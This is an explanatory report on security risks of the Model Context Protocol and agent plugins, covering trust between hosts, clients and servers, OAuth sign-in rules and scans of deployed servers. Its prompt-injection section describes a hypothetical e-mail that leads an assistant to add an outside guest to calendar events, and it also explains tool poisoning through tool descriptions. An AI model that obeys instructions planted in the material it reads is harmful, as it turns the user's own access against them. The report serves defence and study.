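# Security Risks of Plugins and Interoperability Protocols for LLM Agents

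## What do plugins and protocols connect, and what does each part trust?

Plugins and interoperability protocols connect a large language model to other programs, such as a mailbox, a company database or a code repository. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to open a file or send a message. When that software lets the model choose and carry out actions, the combination is called an agent. A plugin is an add-on that gives an agent a new capability or a connection to outside software, and a protocol is a shared set of rules for the messages between the agent and that software. The best-known protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency, calls it the de facto standard.

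The security problem comes from the authority these connections give an agent. An agent that searches a mailbox uses the owner's credentials. An error that would once have produced a wrong sentence can now send a message, delete a record or publish a private file.

### From plugins to protocols

When a model has no tools, it suggests steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the e-mail by hand (Granados, 2026). The model gets the results only if the user pastes them back in. Otherwise, it has to guess what happened.

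OpenAI offered two ways around this in 2023. ChatGPT plugins brought other companies' services into the chat application. With function calling, a developer describes a function to the model, the model replies with the function's name and the values to use, and the developer's own code runs it. Both required connectors specific to one vendor. If N applications each need their own connector to M services, that takes up to N × M connectors, or 500 for ten applications and fifty services. If every application and service implements one common protocol instead, only N + M implementations are needed, or 60. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) makes roughly this case for a common standard, objecting that every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

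At its launch, MCP worked with programs on the user's own computer. It gained support for remote servers, and rules for authorising access to them, in March 2025. OpenAI adopted the protocol that month, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026.

Agents also use two newer kinds of connection, skills and agent-to-agent protocols. A skill is a package of written instructions and resources that an agent loads when a task requires it. Anthropic published a format for skills as an open standard in December 2025. Agent-to-agent protocols, such as Agent2Agent, let one agent pass work to another. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), an MCP server can now publish skills alongside its tools, and the skills update with the server, so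 users have nothing separate to install. The instructions an agent follows can therefore change without any action by the user.

Use of MCP has grown very fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build MCP software, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. A year earlier, there were a little over 90 million a month. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, since automated build systems download the same library repeatedly. But actual use has also grown. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

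Counts of MCP servers vary widely by source. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 in the company's directory as of July. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026), a page from a third-party tracker, has 78,140 listings for 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official MCP Registry. The tracker could find install counts for only 24,806, and the ten most popular accounted for about 65% of all the installs it measured. These rough numbers suggest that a few servers account for most use, while tens of thousands of others have few users or an unknown number.

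### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools and data. The client is a connector inside the host that talks to exactly one server. The MCP architecture guide uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host. The editor creates one client when it connects to a server for Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when it then connects to a server for the local file system.

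A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. A tool is a function that the model can call, for instance to query a database or create a calendar event. A resource is data for the user or the model to read, such as the contents of a file. A prompt, in MCP's sense, is a reusable template for a message or workflow. Tools matter most for security because they can change things in the world and because the model can find and call them automatically, a design that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tools, describes as "model-controlled."

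The host has by far the largest job. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it handles the user's consent, applies security policy and combines the material from all the servers. One of the design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

A local server runs on the user's machine. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it through the operating system's standard input and output, without using a network. Unless confined, the server has the same privileges as the client that launched it, usually the user's own. A local calendar server could read the user's documents and stored keys even if all its listed tools concern appointments. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore advises running local servers in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. It also requires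 clients that offer one-click set-up to show the user the exact start-up command and get approval before running it.

A remote server runs on its operator's machines and usually serves many clients over the web. It has no direct access to the user's disk, but it receives the content of each request and has whatever access to online accounts the user has granted. It must also tell callers apart, which is barely a problem for a local server with a single client. The authorisation framework in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) covers these web connections, but NSA notes that it is optional.

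So the user of a local server has to trust the code they installed and the people who published it. With a remote server, the user has to trust the operator for as long as they use it, because the operator can replace the code at any time without the user installing anything.

### The invoice example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the latest invoice from their electricity company and add its due date to their calendar. The assistant is the host, and it connects to two remote servers, one for mail and one for the calendar. The user signed in to both weeks ago through OAuth, the web standard that lets a person authorize one program to act on their account with another without sharing a password. Each sign-in gave the host an access token, a credential it presents with later requests. Each token has a scope, the set of actions it permits. The mail token permits searching and reading,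 and the calendar token permits creating and changing events.

"Trust" has a narrow meaning in what follows: one party trusts another when it acts on what the other supplies without checking it.

1. Listing the tools. The client for each server asks what tools are available. The reply gives each tool's name, the inputs it expects and a tool description, which is text that tells the model what the tool does and when to use it. The host merges the lists and passes them to the model. At this point the host and the model trust each server to describe its tools truthfully, and they do so because the user, or an administrator, chose to connect it. Nothing in the reply proves that the description matches the code. A hostile server can even place instructions to the model in the description, an attack known as tool poisoning.

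2. Choosing a tool. The model reads the request and the list, and produces the name of the mail search tool with some search terms. The user trusts the model to have understood the request. The basis for this is the model's training and its past performance, which is good evidence on an ordinary day but no guarantee.

3. Calling the tool. What the model has produced is still only text. The host intercepts it, works out which server offers the tool, and has the right client send the call with the mail token attached. The mail server trusts the token. It can check that the token is genuine, that the token is meant for this server and that its scope covers searching. It cannot check why the search is happening, because it does not see the conversation. The design principle that protects the user's privacy also leaves the server unable to tell a sensible request from a strange one.

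4. Returning the text. The mail server sends back the matching messages, and the host adds them to the material in front of the model. The host trusts the server to have copied the messages accurately, which is reasonable enough. Trusting what the messages say is another matter. Anyone who knows the user's address can write to the mailbox. The token identifies the program that asked for the mail and carries no information about the people who wrote it.

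5. Adding the event. The model finds a due date in one of the messages and calls the calendar tool. The host sends this call with the calendar token. The calendar server trusts that token just as the mail server trusted the other one, and it knows nothing about the mail search. Only the host has seen both halves of the job.

6. Reporting back. The model tells the user that the date is in the calendar. Most users will trust this without opening the calendar to look.

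### Authentication, authorisation and mediation

Security engineers distinguish several checks that could apply to the calendar call in step 5, and it is easy to run them together.

- Authentication establishes who is making a request. The calendar server examines the token and concludes that the call comes from the assistant this user connected.
- Authorisation decides what an identified party may do. The token's scope includes creating events, so the server accepts the call.
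- Mediation checks each request against a policy at the moment somebody makes it. The policy could be that the user approves every new event, or that an agent may never invite people from outside the company.

A request can pass authentication and authorisation even if the user never wanted it. For example, a model might confuse two messages and move the user's medical appointment to make room for the payment reminder. The calendar server would accept the change because the token is genuine and its scope covers changes to events.

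This happens because the user gave permission weeks earlier for a whole class of actions, since nobody can list in advance every calendar entry they will want. Narrower scopes do help, because a token that allows only new events could not have moved the appointment. But a scope for "the event that goes with this invoice, and nothing else" could only be created after the user makes the request. Whether the user asked for a particular change can only be judged for each action individually, which is the level at which mediation operates.

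Either the host or the server can handle mediation. The host might show the proposed event and wait for a click. As an example of mediation at the server, the release announcement for the July 2026 specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, who describes tools that confirm with the user before creating a paid project or running a query that would delete data. The server responds to the first call with a request for input, and the client collects the user's reply and resends the call with the reply attached.

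### Prompt injection

So far the unwanted action has been a mistake, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately. Suppose one of the messages in the search results comes from a stranger and asks any assistant that reads it to add an outside guest to the user's calendar events. If the model complies, the stranger learns where the user will be and when. This is called prompt injection, in which the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction.

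It works because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of text. The host builds that sequence from its own standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and any tool results, and the model generates its next output from all of it. Markers can show which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. This training makes a model less likely to obey a stranger's instructions, but it can't prevent obedience the way a permission check would.

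Database software dealt with a similar problem by letting programmers send commands and data through separate channels. The database then never interprets the data as a command, whatever characters it contains. The language models in ordinary use have no such separation.

Users often want a model to report or follow instructions it finds in retrieved text, so it cannot simply ignore them all. For example, a user may ask the assistant to find the payment demand and due date in an invoice, or to make the changes to a document that a colleague listed in an e-mail. The model therefore has to judge, sentence by sentence, what to report, what to act on and what to disregard, and an attacker can write text designed to influence that judgement.

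The NSA describes the same weakness in chains of several programs. Output from one agent may be "misinterpreted as executable prompts rather than passive content" by the next, which lets hostile text pass from one to another. The attacker doesn't need to break into any of the programs, because each one processes the text as it was designed to.

This kind of failure has long been called the confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a program to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. The stranger has no token for the calendar but can act through the agent, which has one. The call looks to the calendar server like any other from this agent, because it carries the right token and requests a permitted action.

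MCP's separation of servers does little to prevent this. The mail server cannot access the calendar server's internals, and the two do not exchange messages directly. But the host puts the mail server's text in the same context the model uses to write its calendar calls.

### What the protocol cannot enforce

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification overview sets out principles of user consent, data privacy and tool safety, but states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The NSA also quotes this statement.

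MCP governs the form of the messages between client and server. A tool call carries the tool's name, the input values, the protocol version and some details about the client. It does not include whether the host displayed a confirmation box or whether a person read it before clicking, so the server cannot distinguish an approved call from an unapproved one. Confirmation at the server, as in the Supabase example, has the same gap because the user's answer comes back through the client, and the server has to trust that the client asked a person.

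The wording of the Model Context Protocol's rules also lets a host call tools without asking anyone and still claim to follow the specification. According to the protocol's overview, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the document follows a common internet-standards convention under which such words have their binding sense only in capital letters, and this "must" is in lower case. The matching rule on the protocol's page about tools does use capitals, but it states only that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a call. Under the convention, SHOULD lets an implementer depart from a rule for a good reason.

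Servers have stricter duties and MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Sanitising is hard to apply to the invoice example. A server can strip dangerous code from an e-mail, but a conventional filter would not recognise a polite English sentence asking for an extra guest as dangerous.

It is debatable how serious a criticism of MCP this is, since no message format can make an application ask its user a question. The NSA makes the more specific criticism that MCP spread faster than its security model developed, and that its flexible, underspecified design gave implementers freedom but left safe use ambiguous. It compares MCP with the early web protocols in this respect. The comparison seems fair, though agents add a difficulty that early web software did not have, because text written by a stranger can change what the calling program decides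 to do. In practice, whoever builds the host decides when the agent should stop and ask, so two hosts that both follow the specification can give an agent very different amounts of freedom with the same mailbox.

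## How are clients, servers and users meant to prove who they are?

In the invoice example, the user signed in to the mail and calendar servers weeks before asking for anything, and every later step depended on the tokens from those sign-ins. Besides the user, the client and the MCP server, this kind of sign-in involves an authorisation server, which asks the user for consent and issues the tokens. It may run alongside the MCP server or belong to a different company.

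MCP makes sign-in harder because the client and server often have no prior relationship. In most uses of OAuth, a developer chooses which services an application will connect to and registers the application with them beforehand. An MCP user can enter the address of a server that the client's developer has never heard of, and the server's operator may never have heard of the client. Each step of the OAuth flow has to link two things, and an attacker can exploit any link that is missing.

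### Finding the authorisation server

When the user connects the calendar server for the first time, the client sends it a request without a token, and the server rejects it with a 401, the web's standard code for an unauthorised request. The client then fetches a short file in which the calendar server lists the authorisation servers it works with. The client picks one and fetches a second file, in which that authorisation server gives the address of its sign-in page and its supported features.

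This step ties the calendar server to its authorisation server. OAuth identifies each authorisation server by a web address called its issuer identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to reject an authorisation server's description if it names a different issuer from the one the client used to look it up. Without that check, an attacker's site could publish a description under an honest company's name, and the client would rely on the false name in later steps.

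### Registering the client

The authorisation server must also identify the program asking for access. At a minimum, it needs a name to show the user and a redirect address, where the browser will deliver the result. The name and address must belong to the same party. Otherwise, a user could approve what looks like a familiar application while the access goes to someone else. The Model Context Protocol maintainers, in a post on client registration, give the example of a malicious program that claims to be Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application.

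Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) supports three methods, which a client should try in this order:

- Pre-registration. A developer or user registers the client with the authorisation server by hand. This works well when the two sides already know each other, but nobody can register every client with every authorisation server.
- Client ID metadata documents. The client's developer publishes a file at a secure web address, and that address becomes the client's identifier. The file contains the client's name and its permitted redirect addresses. The authorisation server fetches the file, checks that the identifier inside matches the address exactly, and refuses any redirect address that is not on the list.
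- Dynamic client registration. The client sends its name and redirect address to the authorisation server automatically and gets an identifier back. The authorisation server has only the client's word for both.

A metadata document is better evidence than a client's own statement because only someone who controls the web domain hosting it can change it. An authorisation server can also accept clients only from certain domains.

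The evidence of identity is much weaker for programs on a user's own computer. Their redirect address is often "localhost", meaning the same machine, and any program on that machine can potentially use it. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *SEP-991*, the proposal that brought metadata documents into MCP, acknowledge that a malicious local program could present a genuine client's identifier and receive the authorisation result. The authorisation server would receive the correct document and the user would see the correct name, because nothing checks which program is listening at the local address. Dynamic registration has the same weakness.

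Under the current rules, authorisation servers should display additional warnings for clients that use only localhost addresses. These warnings probably help only a little, because legitimate desktop clients trigger them too. In their post, the maintainers suggest a stronger remedy, in which the client developer's own servers sign a short-lived statement vouching for each copy of the program. They would also like operating systems to attest that a program is genuine, but describe this as future work.

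### Consent and the one-time code

The client now opens the authorisation server's sign-in page in the user's browser. The user signs in, then approves or refuses the client's request.

A user's approval must apply to one particular client. This can fail when an MCP server acts as a go-between for another company's service and uses a single fixed identity there for all its clients. A browser cookie that records an earlier approval may then let a new client through. Model Context Protocol (2025) warns that malicious clients can exploit this flaw, a form of the confused deputy problem, to obtain authorization codes without the user's proper consent. The rules therefore require such a server to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before passing the request on.

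After the user approves, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the redirect address with an authorisation code, a short-lived string that the client can exchange once for a token. Addresses that pass through a browser can end up in its history or in logs, so the server sends the token later, over a direct connection to the client.

The client also has to match the code to the authorisation server that issued it. Otherwise, it may treat a code from an honest server as if it came from a hostile one and send it to the attacker, which security researchers call a mix-up attack. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, in *RFC 9207*, trace the problem to the original OAuth response, which did not identify its issuer.

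Mix-up attacks only affect clients that use more than one authorisation server. An MCP client may use a different one for every server its user adds, and Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the attacks as more prevalent in this pattern. To prevent them, the authorisation server puts its issuer identifier in the authorisation response. The client records the issuer it expects before opening the browser, then compares it with the identifier in the response, character by character, before sending the authorisation code anywhere.

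### PKCE

The client now exchanges the code for a token. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) ties the code to the program that requested it, so anyone else who intercepts the code cannot exchange it.

Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random secret, *v*, and computes a challenge from it:

*c* = SHA-256(*v*)

SHA-256 is a one-way function. Computing *c* from *v* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a long random *v* from *c*. The client sends *c* with the authorisation request and keeps *v* secret. The authorisation server stores *c* with the code it issues. To redeem the code, the client must also send *v*. The authorisation server computes SHA-256(*v*) and issues a token only if the result equals the stored *c*. Someone who has seen both the code and *c* still can't redeem the code without *v*.

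Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to refuse to continue if the authorisation server does not list support for it.

PKCE proves that the program redeeming a code is the one that requested it, but does not identify that program. A malicious desktop program that starts the process under another program's identity has its own *v*, so it passes the check. PKCE alone does not prevent mix-up attacks either, because a client that is wrong about which authorisation server issued the code sends both the code and *v* to the attacker.

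### Binding the token to one server

Anyone who holds an access token can use it. The last safeguard in the flow limits where it can be used. The client names the MCP server it wants the token for, both when it asks for authorisation and when it exchanges the authorisation code for the token. The authorisation server can then record that MCP server in the token as its audience. When an MCP server receives a request with a token, it must check that the token was meant for it.

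A token that doesn't name its intended service, or audience, may work at any service that trusts the same authorisation server. A hostile MCP server could use such a token, sent to it by a client, to read the user's mail on another service. If an honest server doesn't check a token's audience, an attacker can get in with a genuine token issued for a different service. The June 2025 Model Context Protocol rules describe this as breaking "a fundamental OAuth security boundary".

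The same rules forbid an MCP server from passing a client's token to another service. If the calendar server needs data from a maps service, it must get a separate token for that service. Otherwise, the maps service might wrongly treat the token as already checked by the calendar server.

Audience binding depends on the client, the authorisation server and the MCP server. Clients MUST name the intended MCP server even if the authorisation server ignores the information, but according to the security considerations, audience binding provides its benefit only where the authorisation server supports it. An MCP server that receives a token with no audience has to either verify in some other way that the token was meant for it or reject the token.

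Binding a token to one service does not help much against theft, because a stolen calendar token still works on the calendar service and the thief's requests look legitimate. Authorisation servers should therefore issue tokens that expire quickly.

### How the rules developed

The first version of the MCP specification, dated 5 November 2024, stated that authentication and authorisation "are not currently part of the core MCP specification" (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Clients and servers could negotiate their own arrangements. This did little harm at first because, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, early users downloaded servers and ran them locally. But the operator of a remote server had no standard way to tell callers apart.

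The version of 26 March 2025 filled that gap with what its changelog calls "a comprehensive authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It required all clients to use PKCE and allowed a separate authorisation server. In its main example, however, the MCP server was also the authorisation server, and clients looked for the sign-in page at the MCP server's own web domain. To use another company's sign-in, an operator had to act as a client of that company and as an authorisation server for MCP clients, and keep the two sets of tokens matched. The authorisation rules did not yet require a token to name its intended server (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

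The next version, of 18 June 2025, addressed both problems. It classified MCP servers as "resource servers", OAuth's term for services that accept tokens, and had them point clients to an authorisation server. As a result, MCP servers no longer had to issue access tokens or handle user authentication (Parecki, 2025). The new version also required clients to name the intended server in their requests, a feature known as resource indicators. The changelog's stated reason is "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens" (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). This wording is slightly loose. A malicious server can still obtain a token for itself, but that token shouldn't work anywhere else.

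Client registration was the main authorisation problem for the version of 25 November 2025. The earlier rules had recommended dynamic client registration, which works for clients the authorisation server has not dealt with before but leaves the server relying on whatever information a client supplies about itself. A person using one application on both a Windows computer and a Mac would create two registrations, and an administrator could have hundreds or thousands of records for a single application. Anyone could write to the authorisation server's database through the registration page, so operators had to guard against floods of requests.

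The November changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), lists client ID metadata documents "as a recommended client registration mechanism". Support for them became a SHOULD, and support for dynamic registration dropped from SHOULD to MAY. The new method requires developers to host a file and authorisation servers to fetch web addresses supplied by strangers. Without safeguards, someone could use this to make an authorisation server send requests to private pages inside its own network.

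Metadata documents also made mix-up attacks harder to prevent. OAuth's two main defences against these attacks are the issuer check and a different redirect address for each authorisation server. Lauber (2026) points out in *SEP-2468* that a metadata document is a fixed file and cannot list a separate address for every authorisation server a client may meet. The metadata documents that MCP recommended in November 2025 therefore ruled out separate redirect addresses, and MCP did not require the issuer check until the following July.

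The current version, dated 28 July 2026, adds the issuer check. According to its changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, authorisation servers "SHOULD" include the issuer value, and clients "MUST" validate it when it is present. Lauber chose the weaker "SHOULD" for authorisation servers because not all of them send the value yet.

The change protects users from authorisation-server mix-up only in some cases, although the maintainers of Model Context Protocol write in the release announcement that it "closes an authorization-server mix-up hole". If an authorisation server has advertised that it sends the issuer value, the client must reject any response without it. But if the server neither advertises nor sends the value, the client proceeds without the check. A user's protection therefore depends on whether the honest authorisation server, whose codes an attacker wants, has started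 sending the value. The maintainers expect a later version to make it compulsory.

The July version also requires clients to store credentials from registration under the name of the authorisation server that issued them, and never to use them with another. This prevents what Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* calls "credential replay against the wrong authorization server". If an MCP server changes authorisation server, the client must register again. Clients that use metadata documents are exempt, because their identifier is a public web address that works everywhere.

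The July version deprecates dynamic client registration. New software should not adopt it, but it still works with authorisation servers that do not support metadata documents. The maintainers plan to remove it eventually, and their policy guarantees at least twelve months' notice. By Zuplo's reading, no version published before 28 July 2027 could drop it.

Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these changes introduce no fundamentally new ideas and mainly clarify how established OAuth practice applies to MCP. The history supports this, as Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett credit research from 2015, nine years before MCP existed, with first describing mix-up attacks. Most of what MCP has added since March 2025 is protection that OAuth specialists had already developed for other systems.

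Two connections in the same host may follow different rules, because a new version of the specification does not update software already in use. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one. When the July 2026 version came out, Anthropic was still rolling out support for it across its products.

### What the current rules require

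Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, as did the earlier versions that had an authorisation framework. A remote server can therefore answer anyone who calls it without breaking the specification. This is reasonable for a server that offers public documentation, but dangerous for one connected to a company's customer records. The specification leaves that judgement to operators.

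If a web-based server does support authorisation, it SHOULD follow MCP's framework, which leaves room to use something else for a good reason. The rules become strict once an operator adopts the framework:

- The server MUST publish the file that names its authorisation servers.
- It MUST check every token and accept only those issued for its own use.
- It MUST answer an invalid or expired token with a 401 refusal.
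- It MUST NOT pass a client's token on to another service.

Clients MUST send the token with every request, so a server never has to rely on an earlier request to identify the caller.

A local server that communicates through standard input and output SHOULD NOT follow the framework, since its only caller is the host that starts it. Instead, it gets its credentials "from the environment", meaning the settings the operating system gives a program when it starts. For example, a local calendar server might read a key for the user's online calendar from those settings.

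MCP's framework sets no audience, expiry date or permitted actions for this key, so anyone who copies it may be able to use it for as long as the calendar company accepts it. The charter of MCP's Authorization Interest Group still lists credentials for local servers as a topic for discussion.

### What a valid token does not prove

A successful sign-in does not show that the MCP server is trustworthy. A malicious server can name a reputable authorisation server, receive a token correctly issued for its own use, and then misuse whatever the user sends it. If the user pasted in an impostor's address, the client will establish a secure connection to the impostor. The interest group's charter leaves "server identity, provenance, and trust signalling" to separate work on server descriptions and registries.

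A token also does not identify the person at the keyboard. It shows that someone signed in to the account and approved the client at some point. Anyone who later sits down at an unlocked computer can use the same connection. The charter leaves each host to authenticate its own users.

A valid token is also no evidence that the user wanted a particular call, so a call caused by prompt injection passes every check described above.

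Tabata notes that traditional OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions, while an agent may keep working well after the user's last message. To support this longer work, an authorisation server can issue a refresh token, a second credential that lets the client get new access tokens without asking the user again. Short-lived access tokens limit the damage if one leaks, but a client with a refresh token can keep replacing them until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it.

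## How well do deployed servers check who is calling?

MCP leaves authorisation optional for remote servers, so researchers have had to connect to servers to find out which ones require credentials. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurement in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, for traces typical of MCP software. After merging results with the same address and port, they had 28,715 candidates. A script then sent each candidate the opening message of an MCP connection, and they counted the 7,973 that gave a valid MCP reply as live remote servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these at random and found that only one was not an MCP server.

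The 7,973 servers divided as follows:

- 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication.
- 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.
- 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key, a fixed secret that the caller sends with each request.

A static key keeps out people who don't have it, but it provides no standard way for a user to sign in and consent. If several people share one key, the server cannot distinguish between them.

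Zhou and colleagues also looked inside a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one belonged to a company's customer relationship system and let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The operator had meant the server for internal use and left out authentication by mistake. The case is now listed as CVE-2025-61510 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

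These percentages cover only servers that the two search engines can find, which excludes many behind firewalls or content delivery networks. They also count network addresses, and one service can run at several addresses. Of 1,118 OAuth servers that the researchers later examined more closely, 387 were redundant, for example extra copies of the same deployment.

### Flaws in OAuth sign-ins

A server that uses OAuth can still handle sign-in incorrectly. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues connected to 119 OAuth servers through the Copilot assistant in Visual Studio Code and recorded the traffic. Their software reconstructed each sign-in, from the first request to the token, and could detect some flaws from the traffic alone. For others, it sent altered requests to see whether the server would refuse them, and a person inspected the consent pages. The researchers used their own accounts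 and did not access real users' data.

The researchers confirmed 325 of the software's 379 alerts and rejected the other 54. All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw.

They sorted the flaws into nine types in four categories. Dynamic client registration flaws arise when the authorisation server accepts an unknown program's claims without enough checking. Delegated authorisation flaws occur when the MCP server sends the user to sign in a second time with another company whose service it uses, as 81 of the 119 servers did. Open client environment flaws matter because MCP clients run on machines their developers do not control and cannot keep a permanent secret. The sign-in therefore depends on PKCE and on users seeing what they approve. The last category covers ordinary OAuth mistakes.

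| Category | Missing check | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | Limit the redirect addresses an unknown client can register | 114 (95.8%) |
| Dynamic client registration | Confirm that the client's identifier was ever registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Delegated authorisation | Use PKCE in the second sign-in as well as the first | 12 (10.1%) |
| Delegated authorisation | Protect the return address from changes during the second sign-in | 7 (5.9%) |
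| Open client environment | Insist on PKCE with a one-way challenge | 81 (68.1%) |
| Open client environment | Show the user where the authorisation code will go | 72 (60.5%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Match the redirect address to the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Tie the response to the request with an unpredictable value | 3 (2.5%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Refuse an authorisation code that someone has already used | 6 (5.0%) |

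The nine counts add up to 335, but the paper gives a total of 325. The difference is too small to affect the argument. Thirty-nine servers had flaws in three or more categories.

Seven of the study's nine CVE identifiers, CVE-2026-26384 to CVE-2026-26390, concern the most common flaw. One of the affected servers gives AI coding tools access to records of application errors. Its authorisation server let anyone register a client with any redirect address. An attacker who did so and persuaded a user to approve the request would receive the user's authorisation code, and could exchange it for a token and take over the session.

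The ninth identifier, CVE-2025-69898, covers a vulnerability in a server for editing documents and projects. The server neither checked that the redirect address matched the registered one nor required PKCE, which again allowed account takeover. The researchers describe the same outcome for a database management server that did not protect the return address during the second sign-in.

### What the 119 servers can show

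The 119 servers were far from a random sample of OAuth servers. If they had been one, finding a flaw in all of them would have implied, with 95% confidence, that more than 97% of OAuth servers were flawed. The researchers' automated tests needed servers that allow dynamic client registration, and only 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised it. From those, the researchers removed the 387 redundant entries, 316 servers with strict company access controls, 207 that failed to connect or run properly, 50 that did not support dynamic registration after all, 32 that needed no authentication, and seven that returned a result without any action by the user.

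The remaining servers were those that let a stranger register a program and complete a sign-in. Servers with strict company controls may well have had better sign-ins too, but nobody tested them. The study confirmed a flaw in 119 of 2,428 OAuth servers, or 4.9%. The true share is very probably much higher, but it can't be estimated from these data.

The most common flaw, accepting any redirect address, is also closely tied to how the researchers chose the servers. Dynamic registration is meant for unfamiliar programs, whose redirect addresses may be unfamiliar too, so a server that accepts any address is using the feature much as its designers intended. The flaw is still dangerous, as the seven CVEs show, and five of the 119 servers did not have it. But the 95.8% figure is weak evidence of how common the flaw is on servers where a developer registers each client by hand.

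The results are poor even without that flaw. Of the 119 servers, 102 (85.7%) had at least one open client environment flaw, and neither of the two types in that category follows automatically from dynamic registration. The two types differ in seriousness. MCP requires every client to use PKCE, so an authorisation server that does not enforce it mainly creates a risk in sign-ins started by clients that break this rule or by attackers. The other type is failing to show the redirect address, which would help only users who read it and recognise a wrong one.

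Weak sign-ins are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Among providers that supported PKCE, 43% let a caller weaken or avoid it. MCP servers did worse on PKCE, at 68.1%, but the two samples are too different to compare closely.

A flaw rate near 100% can also reflect a broad definition of a flaw. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) discusses a July 2026 study in which existing security scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers risky, a result the study found unreliable. Zhou and colleagues checked manually, so their count is much more trustworthy, but "at least one flaw" still covers everything from a missing line on a consent page to a route to account takeover.

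Some of these results may already be out of date, since MCP deprecated dynamic registration two months after the study appeared. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude normally falls back to dynamic registration when a customer's authorisation server does not advertise support for client ID metadata documents. Measurements against the new rules have barely begun. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* tracks 39 public servers against 23 requirements, and by 3 November 2026 it had observations for 611 of the 897 combinations of server and requirement.

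### Padilla's scans

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also tested what servers do after a caller connects. Padilla, an independent researcher, collected server addresses from eleven sources, including FOFA, Shodan, MCP directories, code-hosting sites and public records of website security certificates. Padilla confirmed 640 distinct servers in four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, and ran a full set of automated security tests on 414 of them.

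Of those 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Through the tests, Padilla also found 68 vulnerabilities, verified them by hand, and reported them to the software's maintainers. Nineteen were public when the paper appeared, and the other 49 were still confidential to give the maintainers time to fix them. One document-search server put users' search terms into a database query without checking them, so a caller could change what the query returned. Another server had a tool for fetching web pages that did not restrict which addresses it could visit. Padilla inferred from a long delay in the tool's response that it could reach an internal service that issues cloud credentials, but did not retrieve any.

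The paper reports 687 tool instances that offered shell execution, the ability to run operating-system commands, without access control. A stranger who can use such a tool may be able to control the machine. However, Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and listed inputs, and the paper does not report running each one. The paper also describes the servers Padilla rated critical as those with unauthenticated shell execution. No scan found more than 41 of these servers, so each would need several such tools for the total to reach 687.

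The number 687 also appears in *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys. Censys counted 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026 and classed 687 of them as "system control", again by matching tool names. The identical figures may be a coincidence, since Censys counted services and Padilla counted tools. Only about 90 of the servers Censys found had tools with names such as "run command", and Censys did not try to use those tools. Padilla's figure is better read as a count of advertised tools than of machines open to takeover.

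Padilla also found that 193 (41.6%) of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July did not answer as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as test versions on hosting platforms and servers on developers' laptops, but some of the missing servers may only have been offline or slow during the later scan. The share of candidates confirmed also varied a lot between scans, from 4% on 18 July to 12% on 21 July and 7% on 24 July, even though the list of candidates grew only slowly.

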